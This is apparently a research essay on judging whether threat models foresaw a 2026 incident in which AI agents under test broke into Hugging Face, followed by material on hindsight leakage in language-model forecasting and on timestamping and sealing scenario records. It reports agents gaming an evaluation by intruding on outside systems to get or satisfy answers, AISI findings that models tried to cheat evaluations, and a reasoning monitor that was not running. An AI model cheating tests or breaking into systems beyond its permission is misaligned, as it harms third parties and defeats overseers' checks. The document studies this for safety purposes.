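The change in the explanation of the agents' motive matters most for a backtest. In July, OpenAI wrote that "all evidence" pointed to agents intent on solving the test. By August it was clear that most of the agents already had the answer. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it, and they kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

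Suppose someone had written this scenario in 2025: "By the end of 2026, an AI model that a company is testing will break into another AI company's servers and copy private data to steal the answers to its test." A judge who applied the five-attribute matching rule on 22 July would have marked it "same" on actor, route, target, harm and date, and reported a match. On 27 August, a judge relying on METR would have to mark the route "different" because the agents had mostly broken in for another purpose, so the same scenario would become a partial match.

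A second judge on 27 August might rely on OpenAI's post, which still lists the search for solutions as a primary driver, and keep the full match. The two accounts overlap, since OpenAI also describes the agents' efforts to satisfy the scorer, and METR and Redwood found that some agents were looking for solutions. But a judge has to put one word in the table, and that word would depend on which source the judge used.

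The correction can also make a scenario look more accurate. "Hundreds of AI agents under test work together to break into a company and find out how their work is graded" would have looked like a near miss in July and a remarkable prediction in September.

The August version should not be treated as final. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July. They delegated much of the reading of more than a thousand very long transcripts to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, although METR states that nothing important was removed without disclosure. METR had not seen OpenAI's own report and did not check its claims. Anyone scoring a threat model against this incident should therefore record which account they used and its date, and mark an attribute "unknown" while the accounts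 conflict on it.

The new record also weakens Epoch AI's verdict a little. The tests Epoch AI cited covered Mythos and Sol, but another model did most of the attacking. OpenAI describes that model as comparable in scale to Sol, so the tests of Sol are still relevant. However, they measured what a model could do by itself, and METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Nobody could have inferred that capability from the scores Epoch AI listed.

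### Three earlier documents under the rule

The verdicts rest partly on documents from before July, which can be checked for descriptions of the attack. According to Alexander, AI 2027, published in April 2025, argued that companies would train AI systems to complete tasks, and that this would give the systems goals tied to success, which they would pursue in ways their makers did not intend. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, from February 2026, Bengio and colleagues warned that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations.

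AISI's results are more concrete. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported on 15 May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed one simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, also from May, describes similar AISI findings about an OpenAI model.

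| Attribute | The incident (reports of 26 August 2026) | AI 2027 (April 2025), from Alexander's summary of July 2026 | *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026), warning about evaluations | AISI's attack simulations (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | OpenAI staff running a test | Same: company staff training AI agents | Same: developers testing their models | Not stated: the results don't cover who would start an attack |
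| Route | Agents trying to pass a test break into outside systems | Not scored: the summary has the cause but no break-in | Different: models exploit loopholes in the test itself | Different: the model attacked because testers told it to |
| Target | Another AI company | Not scored | Not stated | Not stated: the network was simulated |
| Harm | A break-in and the loss of some private data | Not scored | Different: dangerous capabilities go unnoticed | Same: an attacker takes over a network |
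| Date | July 2026 | Not scored | Not stated | Not stated |
| Result | | No result | No match (one "same") | No match (one "same") |

"Not scored" means that Alexander's summary doesn't cover the attribute, although the scenario itself may. Alexander contributed to AI 2027 and wrote the summary after the attack, so he naturally chose the part that fitted. A judge who awarded a match based on the summary would be scoring his selection rather than the scenario. A proper score would need the scenario's original April 2025 text, including its dates and other claims.

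AISI's results fail the rule because they measure skill, and the rule is meant for scenarios. They are still good evidence for Epoch AI's claim about capability, which doesn't depend on a scenario of who attacks whom.

The table omits the AISI finding closest to the July attack because it was published too late. AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating in evaluations had attempted it. Epoch AI also mentions a model that, given an impossible task, tried to get into the evaluation's own infrastructure and set off a security alert. This case probably comes from the same work. The report on cheating is dated 21 July 2026 on AISI's blog, ten days after the attack began and the same day as OpenAI's disclosure. AISI must have done the tests earlier and may well have known the results before the attack, but the public did not, so the report can't count as a warning that anyone outside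 AISI could have heeded.

### What is wrong with this table

Nobody chose these three documents before July 2026. The table includes AI 2027 because Alexander cited it after the attack, and AISI's work because Epoch AI did. Choosing documents this way favours a match, as does searching for novels about sinking ships after the Titanic sank. The lack of a match is therefore slightly more informative than a match would have been, but only about these documents.

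Other sources might have matched the attack better. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic's April account of Mythos Preview would be rated "same" for its actor and would come closer on the route than anything in the table. Choosing either now because it looks promising would repeat the hindsight bias.

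The rule and the description of the incident were also written after the attack. The second column could accurately have given the route as "AI agents exploit a test in ways its designers did not intend", and the *International AI Safety Report* would then have scored "same" on it. The report would still have had only two "same" marks, because its warning gives neither a target nor a date. A more generous judge could also search that long report until they found a better passage.

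Anyone who fills in such a table in October 2026 also knows what happened, and may mark too generously as a result, or too strictly to avoid hindsight bias. A second judge who had not heard of the attack would be a useful check, but it would be hard to find one who knew enough about AI to do the marking.

Finally, the table has no baseline and leaves out the false alarms. AI 2027 and the *International AI Safety Report* contain many other warnings, and the table doesn't show whether they came true.

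### "It would have caught the initial activity"

OpenAI itself made two judgements about what people could have known, the first about its staff. An internal team saw an agent use the internet without authorisation in late May, and OpenAI writes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals should have led to a faster response. Outsiders such as Epoch AI and Alexander had no access to those signals, so the attack may have been more foreseeable inside OpenAI than outside it.

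The second judgement concerns a safeguard, OpenAI's software for checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It was not running on those tests. OpenAI says the version it now uses would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This is a backtest, and OpenAI's own description of it gives reason for caution. For its review of the incident, OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, "using the hindsight of our investigation". The post does not make clear whether the claim refers to this improved version. If it does, OpenAI tested the monitor on the same incident it had used to improve it. A monitor that raised an alarm every hour would also have caught the attack, so the false alarm rate matters, but the post does not give one.

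## Why an old method cannot simply be run again

Software that monitors AI agents can be run again over a log of what they did. There is no such log for a threat-modeling exercise that nobody held before the incident, so people who want to know whether a method would have foreseen it are tempted to hold the exercise now. They tell participants to work as of an earlier date, such as June 2026 for the attack on Hugging Face or March 2025 for the hospital's cancelled appointments, and they credit the method with any match between the results and the incident.

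Running an old method again on a past incident is a retrodiction, and it can be spoiled by leakage, in which information from after the test date reaches the people or the model being tested. The analysts have read the news, and Fischhoff's students could not ignore an ending they knew, even when he told them to. The organisers have often revised their prompts and checklists too. Suppose that after January 2026 the hospital added the question "What if another system changes the format of our data?" An exercise with the new checklist will almost certainly lead participants to the cancelled appointments, and a year later nobody may remember that the question was new. Web searches return pages that people have written or updated since the incident. If the method uses a language model to draft scenarios, the model's training data may describe the incident.

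Researchers have measured leakage mainly in forecasting. They ask a language model about events that have already happened and compare its probabilities with the outcomes, which is much faster than waiting for new events.

### The question can give away the answer

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a visitor from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because otherwise the visitor could not yet know it. Old forecasting questions can reveal their answers in the same way. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. A forecaster who knows that the question already had an answer in 2025 can deduce that it was "no", since she would have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that a forecaster could deduce the answers to at least 3.8% of the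 questions in one published test set this way, and at least 10% in another.

Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a different bias, because newspapers seldom report what didn't happen. In one such set, even weak classifiers could answer yes-or-no questions with over 80% accuracy by exploiting shortcuts in the questions. Many of the questions were also too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions were like this, though they call the estimate subjective.

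The brief for a threat-modelling exercise can leak hindsight in the same way. "What could go wrong when a company tests how well its AI agents can hack?" is a sensible brief, but organisers who choose it in October 2026 have already given participants much of what they need to foresee the July attack. In June, they might have chosen customer service or medical advice. A fair rerun takes its brief from a document written before the incident, or covers a list of topics drawn up without the incident in mind.

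### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The easiest way to try to stop a language model from using what it remembers is to tell it to use only information from before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus (470 according to the paper's data section). A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. About 200 of the questions had answers before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, and the other 275 or so had answers after the latest. The researchers told every model to use nothing from after 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both groups.

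Li and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in scores between the two groups of questions. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because heavy news coverage fixes an outcome more firmly in a model. If so, the instruction would work poorly for an attack that made headlines for weeks.

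Asking the models to write out their reasoning did not solve the problem. Under the date instruction, about 98% of the written reasoning did not refer to later events, but the gap remained. Models trained to reason at length made the fewest such references, yet their gap was larger, at 0.097 against 0.067 for the others. Finding no such references in a rerun's transcript therefore gives little assurance that later knowledge did not affect the answer.

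Li and colleagues checked whether the later questions were harder by looking at the forecasts that people on Metaculus made in the first two weeks of each question. People scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one, so the two groups were about equally hard for them.

### Searching the web as it used to be

Many methods also look up information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, audited the date filters that are supposed to keep later pages out. They generated 10 to 20 search queries for each of 393 Metaculus questions and searched Google and DuckDuckGo for pages from before the day the question opened. A language model rated every page from 0 (nothing relevant from after that day) to 4 (reveals the answer).

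| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with usable results | 393 | 389 |
| Pages fetched | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages containing later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave a major clue or the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The ratings are fairly reliable: the model's score matched the human one on 76.1% of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

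Later information got into the sources in several ways. The owners of a missile database published in 2017 had kept updating it until 2023. A 2016 article contained no later information, but a box of related articles beside it described a missile launch in December 2023. A page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which revealed whether there would be one by 2024.

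El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions from 2025, after its own cutoff. Its Brier score was 0.244 without any pages and hardly better, at 0.242, with clean pages. With only the pages that gave a major clue or the answer, the score was 0.108. They didn't test the mixture of clean and leaky pages that an ordinary search returns, so leaks may have a smaller effect in practice.

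Even if every page that reveals later events were removed, the ranking of the remaining search results could still reflect those events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with the results limited to before December 2018, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently. The institute became world-famous only with the pandemic, and the researchers suspect that today's search engines rank old pages by what has become important since. A search for old articles about hospital scheduling might likewise put a once-forgotten note on data formats at the top because people have been reading it since January 2026.

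### A date can call up what followed

Threat modellers have to think of possible events themselves, whereas forecasters are given the event in the question. Of these studies, *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) is the closest to scenario writing. Jia had 15 models write hypotheses about the economy. For each of 258 months, a model received the US economic figures as the government had published them at the time and wrote eight short hypotheses, each with a predicted direction. Jia measured how much more often the models were pessimistic in eleven crisis months, such as late 2008, than in three calm years.

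Jia kept the figures the same and changed the information about the date. When a prompt gave the real date instead of hiding it, all six 2026 models became more pessimistic about the crisis months relative to the calm ones. So did four of the five 2025 models, but none of the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure the effect. Jia also put false dates on real figures, and the models' pessimism tended to match the false date. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap between crisis and calm months was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the months by their false dates than by their true ones.

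Jia concludes that the models draw on knowledge of a period, not necessarily on a memory of the outcome. This is a problem for the rerun, because the instruction "It is June 2026" could itself prompt a model to use its knowledge of what came next. Hiding the date helps only partly. In one of the 15 models, GPT-5.4-mini, other context in the prompt accounted for 57% of the leakage. In a threat-modelling prompt, the name of a software version could have the same effect.

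### Why a gap at the cutoff is not proof

Auditors usually check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its knowledge cutoff, and treat a better score before the cutoff as a sign of contamination. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check fails. They scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff, so the answers should not have been in the training data. They then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Relative to human forecasters, four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 on the Brier scale, a gap that an auditor would have read as leakage.

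A model can forecast worse after its training cutoff even without leakage, because its training data cover the months just before the cutoff in detail and this legitimate background goes stale as time passes. Memorised answers also stop at the cutoff, so they produce the same pattern. Suppose that a model's average Brier score on events before its cutoff is 0.10. Without leakage, the score might also have been 0.10, or it might have been 0.20 or worse. More questions would give a more precise estimate of the score with leakage but would not reveal the score without it, because the model never made forecasts under that condition. Zhang and Stadie prove this in general. A model whose accuracy does not drop after its cutoff may therefore still have benefited from leakage.

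Even slight leakage can also greatly improve a model's score. Suppose a model with no knowledge of the outcome would have given 40% to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a faint memory of the outcome moves its forecast halfway to 100%, the forecast becomes 70% and the score falls to 0.09, cutting the error by three-quarters.

This weakens part of the case made by Li and colleagues. Their human comparison shows that the later questions were no harder for people, but it doesn't show that the models' background knowledge was equally fresh for the earlier and later questions. Better evidence for their case is that each model's error jumped at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 in September 2024 and about 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2 in January 2025. Stale knowledge should raise error gradually, though quarterly averages make it hard to tell a jump from a steep slope.

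### Measuring the leak

Zhang and Stadie argue that a backtest score can be corrected if the auditor has one reliable reference from outside the backtest. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the score, and a measure of each question's difficulty that owes nothing to the model, such as what human forecasters said before the answer was known.
2. Find a second model whose cutoff is earlier than all the questions and whose accuracy fades at a similar rate. Its general ability may differ. To check the match, compare the two models on questions from after both cutoffs.
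3. Adjust both models' results to the same mix of questions, and subtract the second model's change at the first model's cutoff from the first model's own change. The remainder estimates the leakage.
4. Add this estimate to the first model's error and report a confidence interval.
5. If the cutoff is uncertain, repeat the calculation with other dates. Where time allows, ask about events that haven't happened yet, which avoids the problem.

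In an invented example, the first model's Brier score worsens by 0.08, from 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff to 0.20 on later ones. The second model's score worsens by 0.03 on the same questions, from 0.19 to 0.22. The leakage is the difference, about 0.05, and adding it to 0.12 gives a corrected score of 0.17 for the earlier questions.

Without a suitable second model, an auditor can look for a sudden jump in accuracy at a known training cutoff, since accuracy without leakage should decline gradually. This measures leakage only near the cutoff, so it should not be used to correct the whole score. Asking the same question in many wordings can at most detect leakage, not measure how much there is.

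To test the method, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of one model on the same 95 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), except that the first copy's text included documents stating the answers to forecasting questions, and the second's had those answers removed. At the artificial cutoff, the first copy's score rose by 0.052 and the second's by 0.012. One document per question was enough to improve the Brier score by about 0.01.

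The leakage estimate depends heavily on the choice of reference model. With GPT-5 as the reference, none of five real models showed significant leakage. When the researchers deliberately used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate for their main target rose to 0.055, which they attribute to the poor match. In another test, they found one clear jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff.

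A correction that removes memorised answers still leaves a 2026 model with recent background knowledge, which a forecaster may fairly use. But in a rerun "as of" March 2025, everything the model learned after that month is leakage, so even a perfect correction would not make the model equivalent to a participant from that time.

### From forecasts to threat scenarios

None of these studies asked a model to write threat scenarios, so their numbers don't transfer to that task. The findings about search probably carry over best, because a page that reveals later events does so whatever the model is asked to do.

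The model's own memory of later incidents could bias a test of scenario writing more or less than it biases a test of forecasting. The bias could be larger because a scenario writer who knows nothing about a specific incident has only a small chance of describing it, so remembering it could multiply the success rate many times over. A forecaster who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question can still get a Brier score of 0.25 by saying 50%. The bias could be smaller because the writer has to recall the incident unprompted. A model may well know the answer to "Did an AI assistant cancel hundreds of appointments at this hospital?" without thinking of it while listing risks.

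Leakage could even make a method look worse than it is. A model told to ignore later events might leave out a scenario because it resembles one of them, although an honest analyst in 2025 would have included it.

Zhang and Stadie's correction works for any score with fixed limits, including the share of incidents that a method matches, and they apply it to programming tests. However, it needs many incidents to detect leakage reliably. With 20 incidents on each side of the cutoff and two models that each match about half of them, the estimate of leakage has a standard error of about 22 percentage points if the four results are independent. By their rule of thumb of 2.8 standard errors, only leakage of about 63 points or more would reliably show up.

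### RiskLens and its later incidents

Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) come closer to AI incidents in *RiskLens*. Their tool takes a description of a new AI product and ranks past incidents by their relevance to its risks. They trained the ranking model on products and incidents collected up to October 2024, using 50,000 product-incident pairs rated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They then applied the same model to 150 products from the following twenty months, during which 1,688 newly documented incidents were added to the original 346. For each product, the tool and a simple text-similarity search each picked one incident. In a blind comparison, GPT-4o preferred the tool's choice for 128 of the 150 products (85%).

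Unlike most backtests, the test has a baseline and a model frozen at a known date. But it measures whether an incident is relevant to a product, not whether the product later had an incident of that kind. GPT-4o also supplied both the training ratings and the verdicts, so the tool may have partly learned GPT-4o's preferences. In an earlier comparison, a human rater agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of 50 pairs.

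A test of foresight could use the same material. The frozen tool would name the kinds of incident it expected for each product, and a judge would count the matches among incidents whose harm began after October 2024.

RiskLens also shows how quickly a method can change. After a study with 21 users, Tang and colleagues added 13 features to the original eight and retrained the ranking model. The deployment setting then replaced the type of technology as the most influential feature. Anyone who tests RiskLens on 2024 products today has to say which version they are using.

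### What an acceptable rerun needs

Workshop participants may have learned about the incident since the method was first used, and that knowledge can bias a rerun. A rerun can avoid this bias only if a language model trained on data from before the incident can carry out the whole method, or if the organisers find people who haven't heard of the incident.

The model must predate the incident, and its release date is the safest guide. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the date of a meeting on 15 November when told that its cutoff was November, though they concede that it may have guessed. In contrast, Jia found that five of the seven models with an official cutoff could recall outcomes only up to a point three to eight months before that cutoff. But a model that fails to recall an outcome may still have read about it, so these earlier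 dates are not safe to use as cutoffs.

A company can put newer facts into its chatbot's instructions, and some services search the web by default. The organisers therefore need to run the model directly, with web search off, and record the settings. When Jia ran the same model at a different numerical precision, the effect of revealing the date fell from 19.3 to 5.6 percentage points. Downloadable models are the easiest to keep unchanged. An old model may also be weak, so if it finds nothing, the method may not be at fault. A model released in late 2025 can't have read about the hospital's incident in January 2026, but it can draw on later information than the people who met in March 2025 had.

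If the method needs a search, it should search web pages saved before the incident. El Lahib and colleagues recommend this but did not test it. One existing system of this kind still uses today's Google to rank the saved pages, so their order can reflect later knowledge. A plain word-matching search avoids this problem but gives worse results, and neither approach can find a page that nobody saved.

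A rerun must use the exact prompts, checklists, examples and brief that were in use before the incident, with proof of their date. These materials may still leave out things an experienced facilitator did without writing them down, and anyone who fills such a gap today already knows the outcome.

The incidents must have happened after the model was released, the last page was saved and the method was written. The organisers should score every recorded incident from that period, not only the one that prompted the rerun. There may be few such incidents. The model's background knowledge also becomes more out of date each month, so a low score on the latest incidents may be due more to the model's age than to the method.

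Since a language model can give different answers each time, one run is not enough. If 3 of 20 runs describe the attack on Hugging Face closely enough to match, the method produces such a scenario about 15% of the time with that model. If none of the 20 runs match, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

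## Keeping a dated record of what an exercise produced

Rerunning an old method is only worth the trouble if the organisers can prove that the prompts and checklists are old. They also need proof for any claim that a scenario was on the list before the incident. Participants' memories aren't reliable enough, because people tend to misremember their forecasts as closer to what happened. The organisers need a file saved at the time, with a date that an outsider can check.

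### Admiral Nimitz and the games at Newport

In 1960 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, told students at the Naval War College that officers there had played out the war with Japan so often, and in so many ways, that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". The usually quoted version makes one exception, for the kamikaze attacks late in the war. If he was right, the war games would be a better backtest result than any in AI.

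Jon Scott Logel of the War College said at the Hoover Institution's online event *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026) that the quotation took its familiar form in 1962, in letters between the college and the retired admiral. In a 1965 letter (listed in the college's archive as *Chester W. Nimitz letter to Charles L. Melson, 1965 Sep 24*), Nimitz credited the college with whatever success he had had in strategy and tactics. That claim about his education could be true even if the games had predicted nothing. The historian Craig Symonds, in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Nimitz Diary Unveils Naval War College Legacy of Learning*, uses the looser phrase "at some level", which almost any event would satisfy.

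Historians can check the claim because the college kept many of its records. In *Winning a Future War*, Friedman (2018) examined all the surviving games from the college's senior course.

| What happened in the war | What the surviving games contained, according to Friedman |
|---|---|
| A long campaign of attrition across the Pacific | The same, in many games |
| Large night torpedo attacks by the Japanese | The same |
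| A surprise attack on Pearl Harbor | Surprise attacks, but none nearly as devastating |
| The battles of Midway and Guadalcanal | Battles between carriers, but no direct equivalent of either campaign |
| An American submarine war on Japanese trade | Small-scale versions only |
| Japan's failure to replace its lost pilots | Nothing; the Americans assumed that Japan would train more |
| Kamikaze attacks | Mass air attacks, but no mass suicide attacks |
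| The bloodshed on Okinawa | Nothing |

Friedman calls the kamikaze the one great failure of the college's analysis, but he still argues that gaming prepared officers very well for a new kind of war. Lillard (2013), in *Playing War*, also reached a favourable view from the college's records and the players' papers. But Japan's shortage of carrier pilots surprised even Nimitz. In June 1944 American fighters shot down most of the aircraft in a Japanese carrier strike force, and apparently nobody on the American side suspected that the surviving carriers had become almost harmless. Nimitz told Admiral Halsey to make them his main target in the next operation, and the Japanese used them as bait to draw Halsey away from the landing at Leyte Gulf.

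The records also contain games whose scenarios never happened. In one, the American fleet sailed north towards Soviet territory to try to bring the Soviet Union into the war. In others, the United States fought Britain. A reader who had only the quotation would not know these games existed.

### What AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027 is only eighteen months old and anyone can read it, but its authors have already had to explain what it forecast. In January 2026, several newspapers reported that they had pushed back their predictions. The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that some of the articles wrongly implied the authors had been confident of a 2027 date.

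Several articles had also compared the authors' mode with a median. The mode, 2027, was the single year they thought most likely. Their median, the date by which they gave a 50% chance, was later. The same forecast could give 2027 a 16% chance, more than any other year, but spread the rest so widely that the total reaches 50% only in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was 2028 when AI 2027 came out and December 2030 in January 2026. Comparing the title's 2027 with December 2030 makes his change of mind look about a year larger than it was.

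The authors had trouble reconstructing their own past views. They could find no record of any numerical forecast by Kokotajlo from 2013 to 2017, and they estimated his 2018 median from a single answer on Metaculus. His co-author Eli Lifland writes that he forgets exactly why he made two of his 2024 revisions. In August 2026, on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he explained that the authors thought the broad course of the scenario was the most likely one, but that each specific detail was unlikely. He thought they had given perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals the AIs develop in the story, but added, "I forget what we said". The authors forecast for a living and publish their grades, so an ordinary exercise will probably leave a much thinner record.

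Readers also dispute what the text means. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's grading of the 2025 predictions, one reader took a line about companies "frequently" updating their models to mean daily or weekly retraining. One of the authors replied that the scenario puts such continual learning in early 2027, so it was not a prediction for 2025. Another reader asked when two fictional models, Agent-0 and Agent-1, were due. The website seemed to place them in late 2025 and late 2026, but a graph circulating online, with one line labelled "Original (Erroneous)", seemed to give other dates.

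The published material has changed as well. The authors added a paragraph to the foreword to stress their uncertainty. They also changed the default forecast on their newer model's website from Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo's. Both changes make misunderstanding less likely, but anyone who wants to know what readers saw in April 2025 now needs a copy from that month.

### What to save

An archive of the hospital's exercise would need to hold more than the published report:

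- *Every scenario, including the rejected ones, in the participants' own words.* The hospital's only close match was among the 28 scenarios it dropped. For one game played by Newport's class of 1928, nobody collected the students' solutions, so historians can't compare them with the war.
- *Any ranking or probability, with a note of what the number measures.* Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes a forecast without one. Some of the company's statements, such as "we expect", suggest a probability above 50%, while others read differently.
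- *The full method, including instructions, checklists, prompts and any built-in assumptions.* William Sims, the War College's president after the First World War, used game results to argue that the Washington Naval Treaty was a bad deal for the United States. At the Hoover Institution's event, Friedman said that Sims had credited the British with guns that hit much harder than the real ones. Historians can only discover such a thing if the numbers survive.
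- *The name, version and settings of every language model, with its unedited output.* The company may withdraw the model before anyone wants to repeat the run.
- *The participants, their jobs, and who proposed which scenario.* A later reader can then check whether one experienced nurse was behind a match, and can keep participants from judging their own work.
- *The sources the group consulted, with saved copies of web pages.* The authors of AI 2027 overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025, because METR had not yet published its study of the question. Their forecast for the end of the year started from that estimate, so they think the grading is arguably too harsh. A list of sources lets a judge tell a bad starting figure from a bad forecast.
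- *The date on which work stopped.* Incidents from before that date can't test the scenarios. Each later grading needs a stopping date too. The 65% estimate for AI 2027 rests on data up to the end of 2025, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised it to 70–90% of the predicted pace.

The archive is worth keeping in more than one place. Records of some of the Newport games survived only because the Navy's war planners had copies in their own files, which are now in an archive in Maryland.

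### Ways to prove a date

The date a computer displays beside a file is no evidence of when the file was made, because it is trivial to change, as a cryptography textbook chapter published by O'Reilly points out. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) explains that to prove a document existed *before* some moment, its owner has to use it to cause an event that other people can observe. This is the kind of proof a backtest mostly needs. Proving that a document was made *after* some moment requires it to contain something nobody could have predicted, such as that day's headlines.

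The observable event can be the publication of the text or only of its fingerprint, a short string of fixed length that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing a single comma gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly construct another file to match a given fingerprint. If people saw a fingerprint in March 2025, its file must have existed by then.

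| Way to prove the date | What it proves | Whom or what the reader has to trust | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public post, with a copy in a web archive | The text was online in this form when the archive copied it | The archive | The text is public; the archive may remove the copy if the site's owner asks |
| A deposit in a research registry, with an embargo | Someone deposited this file on this date | The registry | The text becomes public when the embargo ends, which is four years at most on the Open Science Framework |
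| A trusted timestamp | A file with this fingerprint existed by this time | The timestamping company's clock and its digital signature | Worthless if someone steals the company's signing key and can back-date new timestamps |
| A fingerprint in a public ledger, for instance through OpenTimestamps | A file with this fingerprint existed by the time of this ledger entry | The ledger, which thousands of computers copy and nobody can feasibly rewrite | Accurate only to within a few hours |

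A web post is enough for scenarios that anyone may read, as long as a copy is kept in an archive the organisers don't control. An embargo suits an exercise whose participants want to publish later, and the file is released automatically, whether or not the forecasts look good by then.

The trusted timestamp follows the internet standard *RFC 3161* (Adams, 2001). The organisers send only the fingerprint to a timestamping company, which adds the time, signs the result and sends it back. The company never sees the scenarios, but a dishonest one could sign a false date.

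Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to time-stamp a digital document*, wanted to remove even that possibility. In one of their two schemes, the service chains each fingerprint to the ones before it, so nobody can add a backdated fingerprint later without breaking the chain. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used their ideas since 1995 and has published its current fingerprint in the *New York Times*. Libraries in many places keep copies of the newspaper, so a forger would have to alter all of them.

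OpenTimestamps does something similar with Bitcoin, merging many people's fingerprints into one and writing only that one into Bitcoin's public ledger. Bayer and colleagues described the merging method sixteen years before Bitcoin. It combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one is left. With a million files, each owner has to keep only about twenty other fingerprints to show that theirs is part of the final one.

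Timestamps can also become unreliable, since researchers sometimes find ways to forge an older kind of fingerprint. The remedy is to get a new timestamp by a stronger method before the old one fails. Bayer and colleagues, correcting their own earlier advice, say the new timestamp has to cover both the file and the old certificate, because someone who could forge the old fingerprint could otherwise attach the certificate to a different file.

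### Sealing a scenario that is too dangerous to publish

Some scenarios would help an attacker. Suppose the hospital's exercise produced a detailed account of how to make the assistant release patient files. The hospital can publish a hash commitment, which fixes the text without revealing it:

1. Put the scenarios into a single file in their final form.
2. Have a computer generate a long random string, and add it to the file.
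3. Compute the fingerprint of the whole file.
4. Publish the fingerprint, the number of scenarios in the file and the date on which the hospital will open it, and timestamp all three.
5. Store exact copies of the file in two safe places. If the random string is lost, or if someone's software changes the line endings, the hospital can no longer prove anything.
6. On the opening date, release the file with its random string. Anyone can then compute the fingerprint and compare it with the published one.

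If the text is still dangerous on the opening date, the hospital can instead give the file to a trusted reader, such as a government security agency. The reader checks the fingerprint, compares the scenarios with the incidents, and reports the result without revealing the text.

The random string stops people from guessing the contents. Suppose the file held one sentence in a familiar form, naming one of 5,000 possible targets and one of 20 possible routes. Without the string, an ordinary laptop could compute fingerprints for all 100,000 possible sentences in about a second and find the match. A long report is harder to guess, but people often work from templates, and an insider may know most of the text. With a random string of 64 hexadecimal characters, a guesser who had every word right would still face about 10⁷⁷ possible strings. The string doesn't make it easy for the hospital to replace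 the text later either, since it would have to find a new text and string that give the old fingerprint.

If the hospital wants to open one scenario and keep the others sealed, it can give each of the forty its own random string and fingerprint, and merge the fingerprints in pairs as OpenTimestamps does. To open a scenario, it releases the text, its string and at most six other fingerprints. One of those fingerprints belongs to a neighbouring scenario, which needs its own string so that nobody can guess its text and check the guess against the fingerprint.

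### Thirty-two envelopes

Hash commitments are easy to abuse. Five yes-or-no questions about the coming year, such as whether an AI agent will break into a bank, have 32 possible sets of answers. Someone can write a file for each set and publish the 32 hashes from different accounts. A year later, they reveal only the file that got every answer right. Its timestamp is genuine and its hash matches. If each question was a coin flip, a reader who sees only this file will think the author had a 1 in 32 chance of doing so well by luck, when one of the files was certain to be right.

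An honest organisation can do a milder version of this by accident if it seals a file after every workshop, forgets most of the files, and opens the one that resembles the latest incident.

The remedy is a numbered public list of every commitment, with a promise to open each one by a stated date. If an organisation opens number 7 after an incident, anyone can see that numbers 1 to 6 are overdue. Each entry should also include the fingerprint of the previous entry, so that any later removal or insertion is visible. Bayer and colleagues recommend this kind of chain for laboratory notebooks, where the order of entries matters as well as their dates. If the files are dangerous, the trusted reader should receive every one on the list and report how many there were.

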